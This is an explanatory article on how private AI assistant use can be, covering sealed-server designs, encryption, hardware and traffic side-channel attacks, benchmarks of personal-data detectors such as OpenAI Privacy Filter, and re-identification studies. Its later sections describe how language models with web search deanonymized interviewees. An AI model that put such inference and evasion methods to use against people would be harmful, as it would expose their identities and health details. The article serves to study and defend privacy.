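Apple's system has grown the most. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on software that Apple controls. It planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. Apple's own servers remain in use alongside Google's, and Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, was in service by November, according to Rijo's *Apple's AI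 research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (2026).

Joan may not know when she is using the system. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple devices don't tell users whether a request stays on the device and offer no setting to keep all requests there. Summarising an email in Apple's Mail app used the cloud, while proofreading a text didn't.

Google promises "no access" to the data that its *Private AI Compute* system handles. The system launched in November 2025 with features such as suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its AMD hardware encrypts memory and isolates it from the host machine. The promise doesn't cover ordinary Gemini chats, which human reviewers may read.

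WhatsApp also protects only some chats with Meta's assistant. Its Incognito Chat uses Private Processing, according to PPC Land, but ordinary chats with the assistant do not.

Confer, from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, comes closest to what Joan would want for her appeal. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores. Storyboard18 reports that the models run in a trusted execution environment with remote attestation. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so Joan might have to accept a weaker model than the best from OpenAI or Anthropic.

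### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for a sealed server, because the server would calculate with the encrypted message and never decrypt it. A sum shows how this is possible. Joan wants a server to add two charges, $40 and $25, without learning either. Her laptop chooses a secret number, 1,009, and hides each charge by adding a random multiple of it:

40 + 37 × 1,009 = 37,373

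25 + 52 × 1,009 = 52,493

The server adds the two results and returns 89,866. Joan's laptop divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 65. If the server multiplies the two results instead, the remainder is 1,000, which is 40 × 25. A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server could run one this way.

The toy version is easy to break because anyone who knows a few of the original numbers can work out the secret. Real schemes add a little random error to every hidden number. The error grows with each multiplication, and the server has to keep reducing it, which is slow. Functions other than addition and multiplication need approximations, which add more work.

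*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, published in January 2026, measured the speed of this method with Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. On eight high-end graphics cards, the system took 85 seconds to process the input and 33 seconds to produce each token of the answer. A 400-word appeal letter is about 530 tokens, so Joan would wait nearly five hours. The system encrypted only the last 128 tokens of the input, which is enough for her message but not for the insurer's letter. Proton rejected the method for Lumo as too slow. According to the forum post, the method is too slow, but Proton ignored trusted execution environments, which are fast enough to use now.

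### Attacks on the sealed server

Sealed hardware has a poor record against attackers with physical access. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the key that an Intel chip uses to sign attestations, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a sealed one. They also took private keys from a protected program on an AMD server. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

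The need for physical access rules out most hackers but not the operator, which owns the building and is the party the design is meant to exclude. To address this, Apple takes high-resolution images of server parts before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. It also spreads requests so that an attacker who compromised one server couldn't steer Joan's messages to it. For the machines at Google, Apple says its attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for the components that could leak user data, so a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough on its own.

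Ernst & Young, an outside auditor, reported on how Apple prepared servers for the system between May 2025 and April 2026. The report accompanies Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). It is relevant to hardware tampering, but it isn't a test of the software.

Ordinary bugs are the other danger. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher earned $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Apple's system. Such a flaw lets an attacker use a crafted file name to reach files outside the folder that a program is meant to use. Sealing the environment does not remove bugs from the program running inside it. Apple publishes its server software, which at least gives outsiders a chance to find bugs before attackers do.

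### Size and timing

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length or timing. Assistants usually send answers a few tokens at a time, so someone watching Joan's connection can record the size of each packet and the time between packets. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used packet sizes to reconstruct 29% of assistants' answers accurately and to infer the topic of 55%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained software to recognise one sensitive topic from packet sizes and timing. In a simulation where one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic, the software identified between 5% and 50% of those conversations for many of the models tested, with no false alarms.

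Providers can reduce the leak by adding random padding or sending tokens in batches. OpenAI and Microsoft both added padding after the second study, which makes the attack much less effective but means sending some extra data. The leak affects every cloud assistant that streams its answers, so it's no reason to prefer one without client-side encryption. But if Joan's employer watches the hospital network, it might learn that she was asking about an illness.

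Timing can also weaken a relay. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system in 2025 and found a timing pattern that could identify a user under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because the relay mixes traffic from many users.

### Lost keys, search and memory

If the only key is on Joan's laptop and she loses the laptop, she also loses her chats, and the provider can't recover them by resetting a password. This is a serious drawback for someone whose appeal may last months. Confer uses passkeys, login credentials that a password manager can copy to the user's other devices. A user could also write down a recovery code, though people lose those too.

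Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) describes another solution, which the company uses for encrypted message backups. Tamper-resistant hardware stores the user's key and releases it when the user enters the correct password. The hardware allows only a limited number of guesses, so an attacker can't try every password. Meta says it can't read the backups, and the internet company Cloudflare keeps a log that outsiders can use to check the vault. Joan would have to trust that hardware as well, but she could recover her chats even if she lost all her devices.

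Encryption that keeps the provider from reading chats also keeps it from searching them. Joan's laptop could decrypt her chats and build its own search index, which is easy for a few hundred conversations but awkward on a new phone that has to download them first. Assistant memory can work the same way, with the device choosing relevant facts and sending them with each request. Help Net Security's *Proton expands Lumo AI assistant with encrypted, project-based workspaces* reports that Lumo can already resume work within an encrypted project without the user repeating instructions. OpenAI's background "dreaming" process would be harder to reproduce because it works on many chats at once, perhaps while every device that holds the key is switched off.

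Agents raise a problem that none of these designs solves. On his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that private inference is convincing only as long as the assistant does nothing but inference, the model's own calculation. A useful agent has to communicate with other services. If Joan's agent emails the appeal to her insurer, her email company receives it in readable form, however well the sealed server protected it.

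### Misuse detection

A provider that can't read chats will also find it harder to detect fraud or cyberattacks planned over several conversations. Apple's servers delete each request and can't identify the sender, so nobody can link one request to the next.

Some checks can move inside the sealed environment. In its audit of Meta's system, NCC Group (2025) lists an "Output Guard" model alongside the one that writes WhatsApp summaries. A guard model can block a harmful answer without showing it to anyone at the company. Limits on tokens can also slow a heavy abuser. Apple designed its long-lasting token so that the company could eventually block a device, but hadn't turned on blocking when Dittmar and colleagues tested the system. They also found that Apple's servers weren't checking the token's signature, which an abuser could exploit to evade a future block.

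A guard model that examines one request at a time can't detect a plan spread over a week. It could keep an encrypted record for each user, but this would give up some of the privacy that deletion provides. It could also report suspicious chats to the company. Outsiders could use attestation to confirm what the reporting rule is, but the provider would still be able to read some chats, and a government could demand a broader rule. Green discusses this concern in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2025), in connection with European proposals for mandatory scanning of private messages.

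How much this loss matters depends on the model. Confer and Lumo use models that anyone can download. Monitoring those services would prevent relatively little, because a criminal who feared it could run the same models at home. OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models can't be downloaded, and both companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on cryptography. They have a better reason to monitor how people use those models over time. But Joan doesn't need the strongest model to write to her insurer. A company could offer encrypted chats with an everyday model and monitor only the use of the most dangerous capabilities.

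### The December 2026 discovery and stored ciphertext

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. It says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in those standards. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected algorithms or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026).

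Outside experts have tried to infer the rest from official advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to agree on keys, are broken or much weaker than expected. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, concludes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that some curves are unsafe but that RSA, an older method, seems unaffected. In a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA are at risk.

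The security of Joan's stored chats depends largely on how the system protects the key. Most systems encrypt the text with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and use public-key methods (elliptic curves or RSA) to send that key to another device or server. The methods that the US National Security Agency tells operators to look for, in Valsorda's quotation, are all public-key methods. If Joan's key has never left her laptop, nothing in the announcement suggests that a thief could now read her archive, though it doesn't establish that symmetric ciphers are safe.

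The risk is greater if the system sent the key or the message over a connection that used an affected curve. Someone who recorded that connection could decrypt it when an attack becomes practical. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, and Valsorda thinks that connections without post-quantum protection might become readable much sooner than people expected. Re-encrypting the files on the provider's servers doesn't protect copies that someone has already taken.

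Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, but he isn't worried about who might read his Amazon purchases by then. Joan's policy number will probably be useless in a few years, but her diagnosis could matter to an employer or insurer for the rest of her life. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, which will protect her later messages but not a connection that someone recorded in 2026.

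## How much do the detectors miss?

Broken encryption can't expose details that a filter removes before upload, so it matters how many the filter finds. OpenAI Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, is a good test case because OpenAI published detailed tests of its weak points and several outside teams have tested it since its release in April 2026.

### How OpenAI Privacy Filter decides

Privacy Filter began as an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token from the ones before it. As de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, OpenAI replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that labels them. OpenAI also let the model use the text after each token, which it needs for a sentence like "4471-902-6 is my policy number", where the words that identify the number come after it.

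Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for any one token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to four of them. This saves more time than memory. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) tested several detectors on a workstation graphics card, using 600 WildChat inputs. Privacy Filter typically took 174 milliseconds per input and needed 6.25 GiB of memory.

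It looks for eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins, continues or ends a detail, or is the whole detail. One more label, for "not personal", brings the total to 33. In Joan's message, the model should find her name and her policy number. It has no category for illnesses or employers, so "multiple sclerosis" will stay in the message, and "Carrow Valley Hospital" probably will too.

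In each layer, a token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. Information can travel further by passing from layer to layer, up to about 1,000 tokens in either direction. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a clue on page one can't directly help it with a number on page ten.

The last step is to choose labels that fit together. Suppose the model reads "Joan Petrie rang Hope" and gives each word these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token):

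| Word | Not personal | Begins a name | Ends a name | Whole name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Petrie | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| rang | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hope | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the software took the most likely label for each word, it would label "Joan" as the start of a name and "Petrie" as an ordinary word, leaving the name without an end. A decoder therefore compares whole sequences of labels and rejects inconsistent ones. Treating "Joan Petrie" as one name scores 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Treating "Joan" as the whole name and "Petrie" as an ordinary word scores 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. The first score is higher, so the software hides both words. The decoder uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best sequence without scoring every combination.

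"Hope" goes out unchanged because its score as a name, 0.40, is lower than 0.60. The decoder has settings that shift the balance between precision and recall. If Joan's app doubled the score for starting a new detail, "Hope" would score 0.80 as a name and the software would hide it. That would improve recall if Hope is Joan's sister. But if the model also assigns a 35% probability that the first word of "Hope this helps" is a name, doubling would raise that score to 0.70, above the 0.65 for the alternative. The software would then hide an ordinary verb, which lowers precision.

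### OpenAI's own tests

Privacy Filter's main result is on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six languages. Its token-level precision was 0.940, its recall 0.980 and its F1 0.960.

De Bourcy and colleagues noticed that many of the filter's apparent false alarms were real details that the dataset's makers had failed to label. They used GPT-5.4 to review these cases, and it found about 10,000 missing labels. People checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. Excluding those cases raised F1 to 0.974, almost entirely through higher precision. Recall only went from 0.980 to 0.981, so the higher score doesn't mean the filter misses fewer details. The team tried a similar review of the missed details, but GPT-5.4's decisions matched people's only 85% of the time, so they made no correction there.

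The same team then wrote about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions. In the first, a clue came before the detail ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"). In the second it came after, and in the third the detail stood alone. Recall fell sharply without a clue:

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
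| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account numbers | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Secrets | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

An email address is recognisable without context, but a phone number on its own could be an order code. The model did badly on postal addresses even with a clue, and the model card doesn't explain why. Some of those failures may be partial, with the street hidden and the postcode left in. Joan's refusal letter would be a hard case, because letters usually have the address in an unlabelled block at the top.

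Unusual formats also cause misses. Recall was 0.674 when the writer spelt out digits as words, as in "two six eight", and 0.631 when odd spaces broke up the detail. So it seems sensible that Osaurus turns spoken digits into numerals before checking them. Recall was much higher, at 0.976, when web and email addresses had "[dot]" in place of a full stop.

Recall also dropped as the distance grew between a piece of sensitive data and the text explaining what it was. In one example, the user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later writes "'marigold' is 7281-0543-98217". De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such examples.

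When a clue came before the detail, recall in eleven languages that PII-Masking-300k doesn't cover ranged from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean, compared with 0.956 in English. But the clue test above gives 0.863 for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples, and the card doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the gap between English and the other languages is uncertain. The team also made synthetic texts in 13 languages, in roughly the format of PII-Masking-300k. Recall on those ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

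The filter did worst on SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, with an F1 of 0.545 (recall 0.795, precision 0.414). SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so hiding anyone else's name lowers the filter's precision. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which lower recall.

Fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of the new kind) raised F1 to 0.879 with 1% of SPY's training data and to 0.962 with 10%. This is useful to a hospital or law firm that can label its own documents. Joan can't fine-tune a filter, and she might not want the result, because one trained on SPY's rules would leave her neurologist's name in.

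### An independent test on 32 datasets

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model without fine-tuning on 32 datasets covering 14 languages. They include customer support, finance, medicine, law and news. F1 varied widely even among English texts about personal matters:

| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY, medical consultations | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
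| Kiji, customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| AI4Privacy, mixed synthetic text | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all three, and its lead on customer support was wider in German and Spanish than in English. Presidio ran with its default settings, but companies usually add their own rules, so the comparison best reflects what someone would get without customising the tool. GPT-4o runs in the cloud, so it can't serve as a filter on a laptop, but its score on medical text suggests that a better local model could score much higher on that kind of text.

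Uppala's 0.464 on SPY is lower than OpenAI's 0.545 mainly because OpenAI counted tokens, while Uppala counted whole details and required the start and end to match exactly. Suppose the filter correctly hides Joan's ten-token address and also hides her neurologist's two-token name, which SPY doesn't label. Its precision is 10 out of 12 (0.83) when counted by tokens, but 1 out of 2 (0.50) when counted by whole details.

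The published figures fit this explanation. Recall was similar in both tests, at 0.795 for OpenAI and 0.818 for Uppala, so the filter missed about a fifth of the details that SPY labels. Precision was lower for Uppala, at 0.324 compared with 0.414 for OpenAI. Uppala also scored the medical and legal halves of SPY separately.

On English financial documents, the filter had the opposite problem. Its recall was only 0.490, and its precision was 0.638. It found formatted account and card numbers but missed personal details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits. An insurance appeal contains both kinds of information. OpenAI itself recommends human review and further testing for medical, legal and financial text.

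### Why synthetic benchmarks flatter detectors

Most of these tests use invented messages because researchers rarely have real private ones they can publish. When a program or language model writes a test sentence around a phone number, it tends to include a complete number in a standard format, with the word "phone" nearby. Real users paste half a form, or reply "it's 442 222 47571" to a question that the filter may not receive. OpenAI also trained Privacy Filter partly on synthetic text. It did not use PII-Masking-300k's training examples, but invented texts can still resemble one another more than they resemble Joan's messages.

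Measured recall also depends on what counts as sensitive. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, it left out labels that matched none of the filter's eight categories. *ASIRF* (Priyadarshini and Ghanem, 2026) used wider definitions of sensitive information in new synthetic texts. Privacy Filter's recall was 0.206 on health text, 0.270 on finance and 0.530 on cybersecurity, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 on three established benchmarks. Priyadarshini and Ghanem were promoting a rival system and gave it definitions for those domains, so the comparison was uneven. Still, details outside the filter's categories reach the provider, as do those it overlooks.

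Companies that build detectors often build the benchmarks for them too. Opami, a Lisbon company, launched a detector in December 2026. On Opami's own benchmark, it misses 8.3% of private data and Google's tool misses 59.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*. A company's benchmark usually reflects the same ideas about what is private as its product, which favours the product even if nobody intends it.

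Bad labels can raise or lower a detector's scores. Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, examined a later AI4Privacy dataset in which "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is labelled as containing a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They had GPT-5 Mini relabel the data under written definitions that require evidence from the context. Their own detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 0.237 with the old labels and 0.923 with the new ones, though its output hadn't changed. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones only about 70% of the time. The true recall is therefore hard to determine, but this dataset's errors made detectors look worse.

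Scores also depend on what counts as a match. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.512 when any overlap of the right type counted and 0.171 when the boundaries had to match exactly. Presidio's was 0.195 and 0.145. Part of Privacy Filter's drop probably comes from the labels, which mark "Joan", "Petrie" and "Joan Petrie" as three separate details. For privacy, the looser rule is too generous if a filter hides a street name but leaves the house number and postcode, while the strict rule lowers the score for hiding an extra comma. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well their rankings hold for real text.

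*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors with human annotations of 1,773 real documents from a widely used collection of scans. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. Real text is therefore not always harder, at least when the detector has a good rule for a number with a fixed format. But the annotators recorded eleven sensitive types, seven of which none of the tools could detect. The tools also couldn't tell a home address from an employer's.

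### Whose details get through

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, initials, and references that rely on titles. The risk is greater for names that were rare in the training data. The filter probably catches "Joan Petrie", but if her neurologist's name is unusual in English text, it may expose the neurologist while protecting Joan, who chose to use the filter.

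In Uppala's tests, the average F1 across five datasets was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. Names and postal addresses vary more between countries than email addresses do. The score for names also includes SPY's penalty for hiding the names of people other than the writer, so it overstates how often the filter misses names.

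The biggest differences between languages appeared in MultiCoNER, a set of general texts where Uppala scored only people's names. F1 averaged 0.212 across seven languages in the Latin alphabet, and was 0.268 for Hindi, 0.138 for Chinese, 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian. The scores are all low, partly because the encyclopaedic texts mention many public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. But this doesn't easily explain why the score for Ukrainian was so much lower than the 0.397 for English.

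Uppala thinks gaps in the training data are a more likely cause of the low scores than the way the model splits words into tokens. Splitting words into more tokens could make names harder to recognise, but Hindi words break into more tokens than Persian words, and Hindi still scored seven times higher. The alphabet isn't the whole explanation either, because Italian scored about 0.05 and Portuguese 0.07, though both use the Latin alphabet.

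The problem was milder in OpenAI's tests, with a recall of 0.890 in Russian and 0.856 in Arabic. The test texts were synthetic, covered all eight categories and were full of private details, so they are closer to what a filter handles but easier than real messages. The results don't rule out a serious problem with names in particular. Until somebody tests the filter on private Ukrainian text, people who write to an assistant in Ukrainian should assume that names will often get through.

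Other detectors have similar gaps, even for numbers. Hsu and Berlin measured the share of card, tax and Social Security numbers that detectors found, using examples where the old and new labels agreed. A detector from the chip company Nvidia found 65.5% in English, 50.6% in Telugu and 41.1% in Hindi. Although the digits may look the same in all three languages, the words that show what they mean differ. Hsu and Berlin's own detector, trained on 77 datasets, found all of them in English and about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. All the detectors in this comparison ran at a strict setting that allowed very few false alarms, so a privacy app could catch more by accepting more false alarms.

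### A thousand identifiers

Suppose Joan sends her assistant about three identifiers a day, or about a thousand a year. A detector with 98% recall would miss about 20 of them on average, and the provider would receive those. If each miss were independent, the chance of a year without a miss would be 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million.

Even 20 is probably optimistic, because OpenAI's 0.980 is a share of tokens. Its results by language on the same dataset, which appear to count whole details, average about 0.96. That would mean 40 failures in a thousand, though some would be partial. Other tests imply many more:

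| Test of Privacy Filter | Recall | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, by token | 0.980 | 20 |
| English examples, clue before the detail | 0.863 | 137 |
| SPY medical, independent test | 0.818 | 182 |
| English examples, no clue | 0.584 | 416 |
| English financial documents, independent test | 0.490 | 510 |

Joan's real figure would depend on what she writes. Someone who mostly pastes email threads would do better than someone who pastes bank letters.

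Repeating a detail makes a leak more likely, because the provider needs to receive it only once. If Joan mentions her policy number 30 times and the filter catches it 98% of the time, with each miss independent of the others, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. In practice, misses cluster. A filter that recognises "My policy number is 4471-902-6" will probably do so every time, and one that misses the number in a reference line may miss it in every letter from that insurer.

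Simple software can fix much of this. Casper let users add their own words to its list, and Beskorovainyi's program hides a known name wherever it appears. If Joan enters her name, address and policy number once, the software can search every message for those exact strings without needing a clue or a language model. It would still need a few variants, such as "Mrs Petrie" and the policy number without hyphens. The detector would then matter mainly for details she hasn't listed, including the names of people she mentions for the first time.

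## Can people be identified from what remains?

Suppose Joan's filter catches everything on its list. The provider receives "I'm [NAME1], 52, a nurse at [HOSPITAL1]", followed by the request about infusions for multiple sclerosis. If she also named her town, the text still contains her age, job, town and illness. A reader may be able to work out who she is from these details, which is called re-identification.

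### How a few details shrink the group

Say that Joan's state has 6 million people. The shares in this table are invented round numbers.

| Detail | Share who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the state | Everyone | 6,000,000 |
| Nurse | 1 in 100 | 60,000 |
| Aged 52 | 1 in 50 | 1,200 |
| Has multiple sclerosis | 1 in 300 | 4 |
| Lives in a town of 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 |

Thousands of people share each detail, but the combination fits only Joan. The last figure means that only about one such town in 250 would have a second person who fits the description.

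The calculation treats the details as independent, but they aren't fully independent. Most nurses are women and multiple sclerosis is more common in women, so a nurse is more likely than average to have it. A town with a hospital also has more nurses per resident than average. Correcting for both might raise the last figure tenfold, but Joan would still almost certainly be the only person who matches.

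A common rule in data protection is that any description an organisation releases should fit at least five people. If five people are equally likely, a guess is right one time in five, a risk of 0.2. The UK's standard for publishing health data uses this threshold, as Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *RAT-Bench*. If Joan leaves out her town, four people fit, which is still too few. If she also changes "52" to "in my fifties", about 40 people fit. Changing only her age would add almost no one to the group, because naming the town keeps it so small.

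An attacker can use only details they can check. A stranger might learn Joan's job, town and rough age from staff pages and local news, but probably not her diagnosis. By the table's numbers, about 1.2 people match her job, age and town alone (6,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 50). The stranger could therefore find Joan without knowing about her illness, and then learn about it from the message.

### Details that nobody typed

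Someone may be able to work out where a user lives even if the user never names the town. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests in which a language model infers such facts from ordinary text. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 names the city as Melbourne because it recognises the manoeuvre as one used particularly there.

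Researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess at these attributes was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. The researchers then ran the comments through Microsoft's Azure anonymiser, which masked the places, people, organisations, dates and numbers it found. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

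Masking helped most with facts the writer had stated outright, reducing accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. It reduced accuracy only from 77.9% to 64.2% when a reader had to infer the fact.

These profiles were unusually revealing. Staab and colleagues drew them from forums where people tend to disclose personal details, and scored only the attributes that a human labeller felt fairly sure about. A question about a spreadsheet formula would give a model much less to work with. Inferring an attribute, such as living in Melbourne, also isn't the same as identifying someone, since millions of people may share it.

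### RAT-Bench: from clues to a person

Krčo and colleagues built RAT-Bench to test whether the remaining clues can identify someone. They started with records from a US Census Bureau survey, which contain indirect identifiers such as state, race and occupation, and added invented names, phone numbers and addresses to match. GPT-4.1 then turned each record into a text depicting a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a work meeting. Most of these texts contain five indirect identifiers and one direct identifier, such as a name.

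Twelve anonymisation tools cleaned the texts, and GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, tried to recover the details. If it recovered a direct identifier, the researchers counted the person as identified. Otherwise, they used the census data and the indirect identifiers the attacker had guessed correctly to estimate the chance of picking out the right American. Any chance above 0.2 counted as an identification, in line with the threshold of five people.

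The texts came in three versions. One stated details plainly ("I live in the state of California"), one gave them in a non-standard form ("cali"), and one contained no direct identifiers and only implied the details, for example by mentioning a local train.

| Tool | Stated plainly | Non-standard form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
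| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did best on details people stated, but it damaged the text. It turned "None for me" into "N*** for me", apparently because it took "one" for a number and removed those three letters wherever they appeared. GPT-4.1 kept more of the text intact, but it runs in the cloud, so Llama's result is a better guide to what Joan could expect from a language model on her laptop.

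When people stated details plainly, the tools usually removed the direct identifiers, and the attacker succeeded mainly through the indirect ones. The older tools also missed many direct identifiers written in non-standard forms. Other failures involved repetition, as when one tool hid "John Barker" where a user introduced himself but left the name in where the chatbot repeated it. When people implied details without stating them, the average tool lowered identification only from 32% to 28%.

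### Why counting removed items misleads

Recall, the usual score for a detector, gives every detail the same weight, so a filter with higher recall can leave someone easier to identify. Suppose Joan's message contains ten personal details. One filter removes nine but misses her phone number. Its recall is 0.90, but anyone who reads the message can call her. Another filter removes only five, so its recall is 0.50. The remaining details show that the writer is a married woman with a degree who was born in the United States and lives in a particular state, a description that fits hundreds of thousands of people.

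In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, gender and date of birth were together enough to single out 87% of Americans. A filter that removed 17 details out of 20 and left those three would have a recall of 0.85, but by her estimate most Americans could still be singled out from what remained.

Recall can also mislead when two passages reveal the same fact. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A filter that removes only one of these statements has found half of the sensitive text, but the other still reveals the person's age.

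RAT-Bench avoids these problems, but its figures of 44% and 69% are a poor guide to how many real chats would expose their writers. Krčo and colleagues chose people whose five indirect identifiers already gave an attacker a better than 90% chance of picking the right person. They also told GPT-4.1 to include every chosen detail in the text, whereas few people tell a chatbot their full date of birth. The figures are still useful for comparing tools under hard conditions.

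### OpenAI Privacy Filter in Malaysia

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted RAT-Bench to Malaysian names, addresses and official numbers in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*. They added OpenAI Privacy Filter to the tools and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both to write the texts and to attack them. The table shows how many people the attacker identified in Malaysian English and in Bahasa Malaysia, the national language.

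| Tool | English, plain | English, non-standard | Bahasa, plain | Bahasa, non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 42% | 83% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 52% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a redaction prompt | 21% | 24% | 20% | 37% |

Privacy Filter did as well as Claude Haiku on plain English and far worse on everything else. This fits OpenAI's own finding that the filter misses more details when their format is unusual. Presidio removed so much of the Bahasa text that little of the original survived, so its 28% isn't a success. Claude Haiku was the most consistent of the three, but it too runs in the cloud.

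The Malaysian work also shows how much a test's design affects its results. In the first English texts with only implied details, the attacker identified 5% of people even without a filter. Chew and colleagues then strengthened the clues in 61 of the 100 texts, and the figure rose to 35%. The change was reasonable, since filters can't be compared on texts that reveal almost nothing, but the first texts may be closer to what people reveal in a typical chat.

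### Real interviews and web search

The attackers in these tests had only the text, but a model with web search can also compare it with public pages. Researchers got a chance to test this in December 2025, when Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with some details redacted. The interviewees were professionals, including 125 scientists, who discussed their use of AI.

Li (January 2026) reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that 24 of the interviewed scientists had mentioned a specific publication, and that a model had found the publication for six of them. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors narrows the possibilities to its authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

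A month later, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their model named 11 people, and the team judged nine of those names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, then tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if repeated runs agreed on the person, which left 43 matches.

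| Interviews tried | Identified | Share of those tried | Share of the full group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| All 1,250 professionals | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

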